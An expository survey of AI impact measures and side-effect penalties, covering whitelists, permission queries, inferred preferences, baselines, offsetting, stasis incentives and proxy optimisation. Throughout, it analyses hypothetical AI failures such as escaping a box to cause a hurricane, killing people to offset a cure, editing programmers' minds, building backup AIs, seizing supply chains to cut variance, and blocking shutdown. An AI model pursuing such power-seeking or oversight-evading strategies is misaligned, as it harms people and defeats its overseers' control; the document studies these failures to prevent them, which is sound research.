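In *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 post published a few months before AUP, Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) proposed giving an agent a whitelist of permitted changes and penalising all others. The agent divides its surroundings into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one might be. Suppose it gives an object a 95% chance of being a vase and a 5% chance of being a heap of shards. If an action reverses those figures, 90 percentage points move from "vase" to "shards". The penalty is proportional to that shift, unless "vase to shards" is on the whitelist.

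People fill the whitelist by showing the agent examples of acceptable changes, for instance on video. Each entry has a direction, so the agent may be allowed to turn shards into a vase but not a vase into shards. This answers Krakovna's objection that a penalty on distance treats breaking a vase and rescuing one alike. A whitelist could also separate Yudkowsky's two consequences by including "tumour to healthy tissue" and leaving out "forest to machinery", without anyone having to write a theory of value.

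Turner tested the idea on 100 random gridworlds. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with a whitelist finished them all without side effects, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. This was an easy test, because the agent already had categories for everything on the boards.

The categories are the weak point. A whitelist of objects doesn't protect information, so the agent could erase a hard drive with a strong magnet without penalty, because the object would still be classified as a hard drive. An agent that may not break up a tiled floor might start to classify the floor as many separate tiles, which it could then remove without penalty. If the agent makes a forbidden change slowly enough, the method misclassifies the change as sensor noise. The agent may also try to stop people from making changes that aren't on the list.

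On the other hand, a missing entry usually makes the agent pass up an opportunity but does no damage. If one forbidden change blocks many useful plans, the agent can ask people to add it to the list. Turner thought the method would help with near-term systems but doubted that it would work for much more capable ones.

### Asking which features may change

An agent that asks permission needs a way to choose its questions. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh sort the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those whose status it doesn't know. The agent leaves the unknown features alone until the user answers.

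In one example, the agent has to turn off a switch. The fastest route would dirty a clean carpet. Other routes involve opening a door or moving a box that may contain something fragile. Asking the user about every feature would be tedious, so the agent first discards any feature it would never want to change, whatever the user's answers. That leaves the carpet, two of the boxes and one door.

The agent may then ask a single question, about no more than k features. Let u(q, c) be the value of its best safe plan after asking question q, if c is the set of features the user would in fact let it change. The agent chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*:

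$$\text{regret}(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\big[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\big].$$

Suppose the agent can ask about only one feature. Permission to cross the carpet would save 10 minutes, and permission to open the door would save 4. If it asks about the door and the user would have allowed only the carpet, it loses 10 minutes. If it asks about the carpet, it can lose at most 4, so it chooses that question to minimize its largest possible loss. This rule is convenient because it requires no estimate of how likely the user is to agree, but it can waste the question. For example, if nobody is allowed to walk on the carpet, the agent should have asked about the door.

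On 1,500 random boards, the method always found a question that was best by this standard, and it was much faster than an exhaustive search. The method starts from a safe plan and looks for a better one. The same researchers' *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020) deals with an agent that starts without a safe plan. The agent asks about as few features as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

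The user only has to answer questions, but the agent needs a complete model of its surroundings because it can't protect a feature that the model leaves out. The rule also compares each feature with its starting value. If the agent must leave the cat's position unchanged and the cat wanders off, no plan counts as safe unless the agent can keep the cat still. In the worst case, the number of plans to compute doubles with each relevant feature, so 20 features could require about a million plans. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features, for example by assuming that if one box is safe to move then all are, but only where the designers can guarantee this.

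### Reading preferences from the state of the world

An agent can sometimes learn which changes matter without asking. If a carpet lies on a convenient route through a house and nobody has ever walked on it, the people who live there have presumably been avoiding it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives this example. The method comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which treats the way people have arranged their surroundings as evidence of what they want.

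Their algorithm simulates the past. Let θ be a guess at what a resident, Alice, cares about, and let s₀ be the room as the robot finds it. The algorithm calculates how likely Alice was to leave the room in that state, adding up every course of events that could have led there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta).$$

The method infers Alice's preferences, θ, by picking the values that make the state of the room most likely. The robot then pursues a weighted sum of those preferences and its task.

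Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally good routes, one of which went through a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, the chance that it is still whole is 1 in 1,024. If she does care, it is almost certainly whole. An intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she cares.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with relative reachability and with a penalty for changing any feature on a list. That penalty amounts to an indicator list with a starting-state baseline.

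| Board | Task reward only | Indicator list | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Toy train moving on a track | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Apples to pick, no stated task | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Train needs a battery, and the task includes this | pass | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | pass |
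| Train needs a battery, and the task omits this | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The battery boards show the advantage of knowing what people want. One of two batteries is missing and the train is still running, so the algorithm infers that Alice wants it to run, and the robot fetches the other battery. Fetching it is a side effect under both neutral measures. The apple board is a more doubtful success. The robot sees apples in a basket and picks more, but Shah and colleagues aren't sure it should, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

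In the last row, Alice never went near the vase. It would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival isn't evidence that she did, and the robot breaks it by walking through it. The robot does better if it doesn't know where Alice started, because it then considers routes on which she might have broken the vase.

Alice supplies only her past behaviour, but the designers have to supply the features, how the room changes in response to actions, and how long she has been acting there. The method can also miss preferences that leave no trace in people's surroundings. People want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there, so the method wouldn't infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues say that this hardly matters for household robots but may matter for more capable AI. It seems a serious omission for any system that could alter the atmosphere, and an indicator for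 oxygen would fix it.

People also fail to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that missing an achievable goal doesn't mean wanting to miss it. For example, a robot that finds a week's dirty dishes in the sink shouldn't conclude that the owner wants them there. They argue that no simple procedure can work out preferences from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour could reflect either a preference or a mistake.

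### A goal revealed later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, assume that the AI will eventually learn the right goal, and ask how it should behave until then. The designer knows the true goal R, and the agent has only a probability distribution D over possible goals. If the designer has the same chance p of revealing R at every step, the agent does best before that moment by treating each state s as worth

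$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[R(s)\right] + p\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[V_R^*(s)\right].$$

The first term is how good the state is on average across the possible goals. In the second term, V* is the total score the agent could expect from that state onwards if it knew the goal. The agent also multiplies its usual discount factor by 1 − p. A harmful side effect is then a change that leaves the agent less able to achieve the goal it later learns.

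The best action depends on D, the probabilities the designers assign to the robot's possible goals. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for crossing a room through a vase, which breaks it, and 0.8 for going round it. The robot then learns its true goal, which is worth 10 more points, or 5 if it needs the vase and the vase is broken. If the designers think there is a 10% chance that the goal needs the vase, going round is better, with an expected total of 10.8 points against 10.5. If they think the chance is 1%, breaking the vase is better, with 10.95 against 10.8.

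So the designers' values enter through the probabilities, which Turner and colleagues admit are hard to specify. Their result also suggests that some apparently neutral measures contain an unstated assumption about values. They note that a later method by Krakovna, which rewards an agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, roughly amounts to assuming that every state is equally likely to be the one people want.

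Researchers compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty by drawing 1,000 random goals and revealing each one after ten steps. AUP did better for 78% of the goals on a board where the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, but for only 49% on a board where it could bump into a person. When the goal was to reach the target without the side effect, AUP did much better on both boards. The researchers don't know why the boards differ. It may be that wedging a crate makes many states permanently unreachable, while bumping into a person leaves about as many goals achievable as before. If so, random goals don't capture the harm of hurting people, and D has to include goals that people actually have.

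The model also assumes that the designer will state the whole goal at once, at a time the agent can't influence. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might prevent people from correcting it.

### Recent work on learning what people mind

Newer methods get the values from feedback or from written rules. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot can ask a person to approve an action, correct it or choose the safer of two. It weighs what it has learned from each kind of feedback against the person's effort. In simulations, it reduced side effects about as well as the alternatives or better. It learned the most from the fewest queries when it asked for corrections, but these required someone to watch it constantly.

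The experiments used simulated or previously recorded feedback, and the method assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate. An earlier survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021), lists expense, bias and delay among the main obstacles to learning from real people.

For language-model agents, *RLVP* (2026) combines a reward for the outcome with a penalty for breaking rules along the way. Phoning a customer outside business hours doesn't affect whether a billing dispute gets resolved, so a reward for resolving it can't teach an agent to wait until morning. Agents trained on outcomes alone broke such rules in nearly every episode. With the penalty, they broke almost none and still completed most of their tasks. But someone had to think of each rule and write a check for it.

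Penalties can also make an agent less helpful. The agents in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty reduced the rate of harm among the favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, down from 77.5% to 70.5%. Feedback that identified the exact code behind a later failure instead helped the agents keep granting favours and find safer ways to do so.

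Models may need separate training to ask for permission. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports on small models trained with examples of what not to do. None of them learned to ask which contact the user meant when a new task left this unclear.

Large language models may still need instruction about which changes matter. Their training data contains a great deal about what people mind, but knowing about human preferences doesn't guarantee that a model will act on them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave 16 models 205 requests with unstated requirements, such as respecting privacy, and the best model passed 48.3%. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) had 23 models plan tasks for robots. Nearly all the failures of the five best planners were plans that would have worked but were unsafe,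 often because the model had overlooked something in the surroundings. Stronger models have come out since both tests.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Those who prefer neutral measures reply that a written or learned list is most likely to fail when something unexpected happens, which is when people most need protection. Schimpf and Fluri argue that the world has a practically infinite number of states, that people can assign reliable values to only a few of them, and that ignoring the others can be catastrophic. Designers therefore need some blanket protection for everything they haven't valued.

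Designers of ordinary products already fail to foresee some side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The designers discovered this danger only after people in Asia began using the robots.

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, is more optimistic about lists, at least of prohibitions. Cheng argues that preferences depend on context and can't all be written down, whereas prohibitions are separate and finite, and can be checked one at a time. As evidence, Cheng notes that language models trained only on examples of what is wrong can match models trained in the standard way. That is a good reason to teach prohibitions, but it doesn't show that anyone would have thought to prohibit the vacuum cleaner's mistake.

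The strength of the objection depends on how the AI treats things nobody has mentioned. It is strong against Anand and Saisubramanian's robot, which starts by assuming that none of its actions has side effects, and against Shah's robot, which broke the vase it had no evidence about. It is weaker against Turner's whitelist and Zhang's questions, which rule out any change that nobody has approved, though they protect only what the AI's model includes.

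Neutral measures don't protect against every unforeseen side effect either. Schimpf and Fluri point out that an agent using relative reachability or AUP has to learn about its surroundings before the measure works. If it learns in a simulator, the lessons may not carry over to the real world. If it learns in the real world, nothing prevents it from causing side effects in the meantime.

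## Does penalising change reward control of the world?

A neutral measure of change can also give an AI a reason to seek power. The AI can lower its penalty by disturbing less, or by controlling the world well enough to undo whatever it disturbed. Undoing those changes may take far more power than the task itself, so a penalty that makes it worthwhile would produce the kind of AI the designers were trying to avoid.

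In 2012, in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI with coarse-grained indicators would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects (the large consequences that small acts can have through chaotic processes such as the weather). In his example, someone asks a sealed AI whether a certain computer program ever stops running. The AI answers yes, and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, escapes and destroys Florida in the way that most closely resembles a hurricane.

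### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, was also pessimistic about the proposal but thought this objection failed. Part of his reply is arithmetic. Suppose the task score u lies between 0 and 1 and the AI can always do nothing, written ∅. It chooses a plan only if

$$u(\text{plan}) - \mu R(\text{plan}) \ \ge\ u(\varnothing) - \mu R(\varnothing).$$

Since u is at most 1 for the plan and at least 0 for doing nothing, it follows that

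$$\mu R(\text{plan}) \ \le\ 1 + \mu R(\varnothing).$$

If doing nothing has no impact, the last term is zero, and the AI never chooses a plan with a penalty above 1. The designers then need a measure that gives massive nanotechnology a penalty above 1 but still leaves some useful plan with a positive score. Christiano thought this wasn't so hard, at least where the AI should have very little effect on the indicators.

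The penalty depends on what the AI believes, and butterfly effects hardly change its beliefs. Christiano suggested picturing a Florida hurricane as the result of a million events, including the sneeze, any one of which would reverse the outcome if it went the other way. If there were only 1,000 such events and the AI could predict each of the other 999 with 99% confidence, learning that the sneeze happened would change its estimated probability of a hurricane by 0.98⁹⁹⁹, or about two in a billion. The AI's forecast would be almost the same with or without the sneeze, even though the sneeze determined whether the hurricane happened. With only ten events, the change would be 83 percentage points.

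Yudkowsky answered that a single predictable effect would be enough to bring the problem back. He imagined an AI that foresees its answer will make a researcher leave their partner, and then does everything it can to reunite the couple. Another commenter described a question whose answer proves a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer wouldn't help, because people would infer from the refusal how important the answer was.

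Christiano proposed counting only what happens outside the box during the next hour, destroying everything in the box except the answer before the hour is up, and reading the answer afterwards. The AI would then have no reason to care about the couple. Yudkowsky objected that the safety now came from the time limit, the short answer and the destruction of the computer, so the impact measure added nothing. Christiano described the set-up as a formal way of telling the AI to stay in its box, and said he had only been arguing that butterfly effects were not the obstacle.

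Christiano seems right about effects the AI can't predict, and Yudkowsky about effects it can. The arithmetic also limits only the penalty an AI will accept, not the power it may use. An AI that controlled the whole world would incur no penalty if it held every indicator at its forecast value. The indicators therefore have to detect the first steps towards control, as Armstrong and Levinstein accept.

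### When doing nothing has a cost

The limit on the penalty includes the term μR(∅), the penalty for doing nothing. This term is zero with the inaction baseline, or close to zero if people react to an idle AI, but it can be huge with the starting-state baseline because the world changes whatever the AI does.

Suppose that ten years of ordinary change would give an idle AI a penalty of 40, and that the AI could reduce this to 15 by taking over the country and suppressing most of the change. The AI scores −40 if it does nothing and 1 − 15 = −14 if it takes over and completes the task. The inequality holds for any penalty up to 41, so it doesn't rule out the takeover. Raising μ makes the takeover more attractive. Christiano's reply therefore fails for the starting-state baseline in any world that changes by itself.

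Something similar can happen under the inaction baseline once a job has begun. The AI would have incurred no penalty if it had never acted, but it no longer has that option. In the Florida story, the AI works out the effect of its answer only after the person has sneezed. If it does nothing more, the whole penalty remains, and only a replacement hurricane will reduce it. Armstrong replied to Yudkowsky that an AI able to untangle a butterfly effect would do nothing, but that works only if the AI sees the effect before it acts.

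One commenter thought the designers should apply the penalty to each subgoal, so that the AI could not justify a large deliberate impact as a way to correct a large accidental one. This works only if the AI has clearly separate subgoals and keeps them when it modifies itself.

Yudkowsky's objection covers several different failures, which come from different features of the penalty.

### Offsetting

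An AI is *offsetting* when it undoes a wanted or harmless effect of its task in order to bring an indicator back to baseline. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that cures cancer does this if it kills people to keep the death rate unchanged.

Suppose the cure saves 1,000 lives a year, the indicator is the annual number of deaths, and the cure is worth 1 point. An AI that leaves everyone alone afterwards scores 1 − 1,000μ, while an AI that causes 1,000 other deaths keeps the indicator unchanged and scores 1. The second AI scores higher for every positive μ, and the gap grows as μ increases.

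The inaction baseline produces this failure because the baseline world never contains the cure. Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to the task reward. Designers reward the AI for completing the task but can't assign a reward to every consequence that made the task worth doing. The penalty then counts the unrewarded consequences as damage.

Extra indicators help only in some combinations. If the list separates cancer deaths from other deaths and adds up the changes, curing 1,000 people of cancer has an impact of 1,000, while curing them and killing 1,000 others has an impact of 2,000, so the AI has no reason to kill. If the designers also include total deaths, both plans have an impact of 2,000. The AI could also restore all three figures by giving 1,000 other people fatal cancer.

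The vase experiments by Krakovna and colleagues showed that the stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to offset. But some offsetting is useful. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. Lindner and colleagues add a vase that the wind will knock over if the agent leaves the door open.

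The table gives the total change for a list with one indicator, either deaths or broken vases. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent predicts what will happen if it does nothing further and adds up how much each action changes that prediction.

| Plan | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cure the patients and leave everyone alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cure the patients and cause 1,000 other deaths | 0 | 2,000 |
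| Open the door and leave it open | 1 | 1 |
| Open the door and close it behind you | 0 | 2 |

The inaction baseline favours undoing the change in both cases, while the stepwise baseline favours leaving it. People want the AI to leave the survivors alone and to close the door, and neither baseline favours both. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for closing the door to save the vase, because by then the vase is predicted to break. A measure that counted only losses would not penalise closing the door, but it would give the agent no reason to close it either.

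The same fault can cause a death in another of Krakovna's examples, where an AI has to accelerate a car to reach its destination and there is a red light on the way. Once the car is moving, it keeps going unless the AI acts. The baseline world then also includes a collision with a pedestrian, so the penalty gives the AI no reason to brake.

Lindner and colleagues propose that offsetting is good when it reverses something the AI did only as a means to the task, such as opening the door, and bad when it reverses a consequence of completing the task. No baseline contains this distinction, so it has to come from another source.

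Krakovna's post suggests keeping the inaction baseline but rewarding the AI only in states where the task remains done. A robot that took a vase off a conveyor belt would then lose reward if it put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the AI ignore harm in the states it is pursuing. They add that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an AI that goes on earning reward has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. The proposal also doesn't protect the 1,000 strangers, because the AI can kill them while the patients remain cured.

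A variant for tasks with infrequent rewards does better by restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the AI earns a reward. The agent would close the door on its way to the shop, before the reward arrives. After a cure, the survivors would become part of the new baseline, and killing anyone would count as a change. But an AI that arranged the cure and the deaths at the same moment would still avoid the penalty.

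Naiff and Goel consider restarting the baseline at regular intervals instead, which would give the AI a reason to undo recent changes but not old ones. They think this may be a reasonable compromise, because reversing an old change can severely harm people who have since made decisions based on it. Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as an unsolved problem that calls for a new baseline.

### Stasis incentives

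A *stasis incentive* is a reason for the AI to control other people or processes so that the world stays near the baseline. The starting-state baseline creates the most obvious one, because the AI is penalised for every change that anybody makes. The inaction baseline removes it, as the sushi experiments showed.

The inaction baseline still penalises the AI for people's reactions to it. After a cure for cancer, investors would move their money, hospitals would close wards and researchers would turn to other diseases. None of this would have happened without the AI, so it is penalised for whatever it can foresee. Yudkowsky suggests that it might edit its programmers' minds so that they do what they would have done if it had never acted. If people were running the AI as a safety experiment, it would have a reason to prevent them from learning anything.

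The stepwise baseline helps because, once people have reacted, their new behaviour belongs to the baseline and the AI gains nothing by reversing it. But the AI can still reduce its penalty by preventing reactions in advance. It may also prepare the world so that its future work disturbs less. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI whose job is to paint cars pink uses nanomachines that also quietly set up a weather-control system. If each of 100 later jobs would otherwise add a penalty of 0.1 for disturbing the weather, and building the control system adds a single penalty of 3, building it reduces the total penalty by 7.

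An AI that minimises its impact on each job separately has no reason to build the system. But Yudkowsky points out that during one job it might build a backup AI that would take over the next job if the original stopped. On the next job, doing nothing would lead to almost the same result as acting, because the backup would do the work, so the AI would count its own impact as close to zero however much it changed the world.

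### Permissiveness in chaotic systems

If any action rearranges the weather, a penalty for changing the weather can't discourage an AI from steering it. The earlier hurricane is equally likely to strike any of 100 places. An AI that walks across a room has a 99% chance of changing where the hurricane strikes, and so does an AI that deliberately sends it to a chosen city. If the penalty measures the chance of a different outcome, it is the same for both plans.

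Lindner and colleagues note that switching to the stepwise baseline doesn't solve this, because in a chaotic environment even a single action leads to a fundamentally different state from a single moment of inaction.

Armstrong's rule of estimating each probability separately before subtracting solves this problem, at least for an AI with limited foresight. The AI then incurs no penalty for disturbing the weather by walking across the room, but it is penalised for aiming the hurricane, because that raises the probability for the chosen city from 0.01 to nearly 1, a difference of about 0.99.

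This protection weakens as prediction improves. An AI with a powerful physics engine might know where the hurricane would go if the AI crossed the room, and the penalty for crossing would return. Lindner and colleagues expect such an AI to do nothing if the penalty weight is high. With a low weight it can act, but the penalty no longer distinguishes harmful side effects from ordinary chaotic changes. They think this matters most for typical actions such as moving, which nearly every task needs. A large penalty for firing a weapon would limit the AI much less.

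Making the AI worse at prediction would also make it worse at avoiding harm. Another possibility is to use coarser indicators. For example, an AI that forecasts demand for an online shop doesn't need a separate model of each customer. Lindner and colleagues reply that some chaotic effects, including the weather, still appear in coarse indicators, and that an advanced AI may change how it represents the world.

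Christiano's point about beliefs is therefore least reassuring for the most capable AI. An AI that can predict its butterfly effects may also be able to cancel them. Naiff and Goel also raise the risk that an AI tampers with its own beliefs to lower the penalty. The AI might not have to believe anything false to do this, since avoiding information about where the hurricane would go could be enough.

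### Rewarding certainty

Armstrong later argued that even a modest, ordinary target can make an AI seek control. Suppose an AI makes widgets, and its designers want 15 of them. They avoid asking for as many as possible, because that would reward it for taking over more and more resources. Instead they score it by −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. If m is the expected value of v, the expected score is

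$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(v-15)^2\right] = -\mathrm{Var}(v) - (m-15)^2.$$

The AI can bring the last term to zero by doing its job and making 15 widgets on average. The other term is the *variance*, which measures how widely v is spread around its average. To reduce it, the AI has to make the result more certain.

| Plan | Average | Standard deviation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory normally | 15 | 2 | −4 |
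| Add spare machines and extra stock | 15 | 1 | −1 |
| Control the suppliers, the power grid and anyone who might interfere | 15 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

All three plans meet the target on average, but the AI prefers the one with the most control. Armstrong notes that the problem would remain without the square. Any score that peaks at 15 falls on both sides, so spread in the number of widgets lowers the average score. The designers avoided an extreme number of widgets, but they gave the AI a reason to make the variance extremely low.

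The argument also applies to an indicator that the AI must keep at a set value. Suppose the value is 2% economic growth, and growth normally varies around 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With a squared penalty, the average penalty for doing nothing is 2.25, and the AI can reduce this by managing the economy itself. Christiano's condition fails again, because doing nothing is penalised.

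An inaction baseline doesn't always remove the reward for control. If the AI compares one possible future that includes it with an independently sampled future that doesn't, growth varies in both, so the average squared gap is 4.5 even if the AI does nothing. The AI can halve this penalty by fixing growth at exactly 2%.

Armstrong and Levinstein's R avoids this problem because it compares two forecasts, so it penalises the AI for making the future unusually certain. For instance, an indicator might be equally likely to fall into any of ten bins without the AI. If the AI forces it into one of them, the probability of that bin rises from 0.1 to 1, and R is 0.9.

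Wide bins greatly reduce the penalty for control. In the earlier example of a single indicator, the reading was normal with probability 0.95 if the AI was off, and a modest plan scored 0.75 with μ at 5. A plan that completed the whole task and forced the indicator to read normal with certainty would have an R of only 0.05. It would score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the same as the modest plan. With any lower μ, the AI would prefer the plan that controls the indicator.

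In his 2012 post, Armstrong also suggests comparing the general shape of the two forecasts, including their variance, without matching up particular worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein explain that the future is normally spread over many possibilities, while a powerful unconstrained AI would concentrate it on the few that suit its goal. They concede that this comparison reveals very little about what is in those futures. An AI might reproduce the right shape while still optimising the world for its own goal.

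Neither comparison removes the AI's incentive to make its own success more certain, because that incentive comes from the task score u. Davidad's cap on the probability of success addresses it.

### Using uncertainty about people

Davidad's remedy for the incentive to control people, in *A list of core AI safety problems*, relies on *Knightian* uncertainty about human behaviour, in which the AI has a set of possible models but no probabilities for choosing among them. The argument seems to work as follows:

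1. The designers give the AI many models of how people might behave, with large differences between them.
2. For each plan, the AI calculates how far events in each model would diverge from what would happen in that same model if no powerful AI acted.
3. It judges the plan by the largest of these divergences.
4. Other things being equal, it chooses the plan whose largest divergence is smallest.

Suppose an AI is repairing a town's water pumps on market day. One of its models predicts that 100 people would normally go to the market, another predicts 500, and a third predicts 900. Noise from the repairs will keep 20 people at home. The AI can accept this or somehow make exactly 500 people go.

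| Plan | Divergence if 100 would go | If 500 would go | If 900 would go | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Make 500 people go | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

If the AI had only the middle model, it would control the crowd, because that would reduce the divergence from 20 to 0. With all three models, its best option is to leave people alone, because it doesn't know what they would have done and so can't imitate it.

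The result depends on comparing each model with its own status quo. If the AI instead used a single forecast of 500 people for all three models, the largest divergence would be 420 if it left people alone and zero if it made 500 people go. More uncertainty would then strengthen the incentive to control people. Davidad presumably intends the comparison within each model, since the remedy doesn't work otherwise, but did not answer a reader who asked for a definition of divergence. Another reader suggested that the plan's time limit would make it less likely to change people's values, but did not define divergence.

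Even with the favourable definition, judging by the worst case may prevent useful work. In some conceivable model, people panic when they see the repairs, and all 900 stay at home. The repair then has a divergence of 900, compared with zero for doing nothing. The designers would have to exclude such models, so they would still need to know something about people.

The uncertainty also has to last, because if the AI watches the town long enough to rule out the models with 100 and 900 people, it will have a reason to control the crowd again. Davidad wants the models to make few assumptions about human behaviour, and considers it misuse to give the AI a detailed model of how people's nervous systems respond to language. That would seem to exclude many jobs that require the AI to understand people well. When another commenter doubted that the mathematics would be ready, davidad agreed and put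 the chance of the whole architecture working in time at about 30%.

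## What happens to the things the list leaves out

An AI can leave every indicator on its list unchanged, have no interest in controlling anybody, and still ruin something the list omits. Any finite list will omit something, and how much that matters depends on whether the AI gains by using up the things its designers forgot.

### Competition for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L *attributes*, each of which is something people care about and want more of. The attributes compete for resources, so only some combinations are possible. Let s stand for the values of all the attributes, and let C(s) be a cost that rises with each of them. A state is possible only if

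$$C(s) \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad s_i \ge b_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where b_i is the lowest value that attribute i can take. People's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. The AI maximises a *proxy*, a score that counts only some of them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy's value, so the state could not have been final.

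One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, but they reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality. In a simulation, total utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The same thing eventually happened when the system was rewarded for any other pair of attributes.

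### A list with one thing missing

A smaller example shows what a list of indicators changes. A region has 100 units of resources. Three things that people value, a, b and c, use 30 units each, and 10 units lie idle. People's utility is

$$U = \log a + \log b + \log c,$$

with natural logarithms, so an extra unit matters less where there is already plenty. The AI's task is to increase a. The designers put b on the list, and the AI keeps it at exactly 30. Nobody thought of c.

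| What the AI has done | a | b | c | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10.20 |
| Used the idle resources | 40 | 30 | 30 | 10.49 |
| Taken a third of c | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10.31 |
| Taken two thirds of c | 60 | 30 | 10 | 9.80 |
| Taken nearly all of c | 69 | 30 | 1 | 7.64 |
| Continued | 69.99 | 30 | 0.01 | 3.04 |
| Continued | 69.9999 | 30 | 0.0001 | −1.56 |

U drops below its starting value when c reaches about 17. Between the fifth row and the sixth, a grows by less than 1.5% and U falls by 4.6. As c approaches zero, U falls without limit, although a never reaches 70.

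Protecting b can even make matters worse, because an incomplete list can concentrate the damage on whatever it omits. Suppose the task requires a = 60, so the AI needs 20 units beyond the idle ones. Without a list, it might take 10 from b and 10 from c, leaving U at 10.09. With b on the list, it has to take all 20 from c, leaving U at 9.80.

### When an omission does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an exact condition for utility to fall this way. For every level of utility u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be *compact*. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. (The example satisfies this if log a, log b and log c count as the attributes.) If the condition holds and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimising any proxy brings utility to u or below, however low u is. If the condition doesn't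 hold, there is no such guarantee.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

The set is provably compact if each sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, and no attribute ever becomes almost free. In the example, the sensitivity of a is 1/a and that of c is 1/c. When c has fallen to 1, a unit of resources would do 69 times as much good in c as in a, but the AI keeps moving resources from c to a.

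The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that anyone ends up worse off. If a law keeps c from falling below 20, the AI stops at a = 50 and U is 10.31, which is better than the start. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and forgetting something important can do great harm even with such a limit.

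Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present. An AI that maximises the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they are today. The condition seems easy to satisfy. For example, a world without breathable air would be worse than the present one whatever else it contained. The condition also requires people only to rank states, not to put numbers on them. But Neth's result, like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, describes where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins.

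### What holding everything else fixed achieves

The same model contains the best formal argument for holding things fixed. Let J be the attributes in the proxy and K the missing ones, whose starting values are s_K⁰. Suppose the AI keeps every attribute in K at its starting value, and the proxy is people's own utility with those values filled in:

$$\tilde U(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K^0).$$

Then every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the example, an AI that holds both b and c fixed stops at a = 40, and U rises from 10.20 to 10.49 without anyone having to work out how much b and c matter.

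The guarantee requires the AI to hold every missing attribute fixed, so forgetting c is enough to lose the guarantee. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult because the set of missing attributes is presumably large and unknown. Neth doubts that it is possible at all, since people often leave an attribute out of a proxy because they can't measure it. Armstrong's proposal partly avoids this problem because his AI only has to forecast the indicators, but someone still has to name them.

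Holding everything fixed also blocks improvements. If the region starts with a = 10, b = 30, c = 60 and nothing idle, an AI that holds b and c fixed can do nothing. U stays at 9.80, although an equal split would raise it to 10.52.

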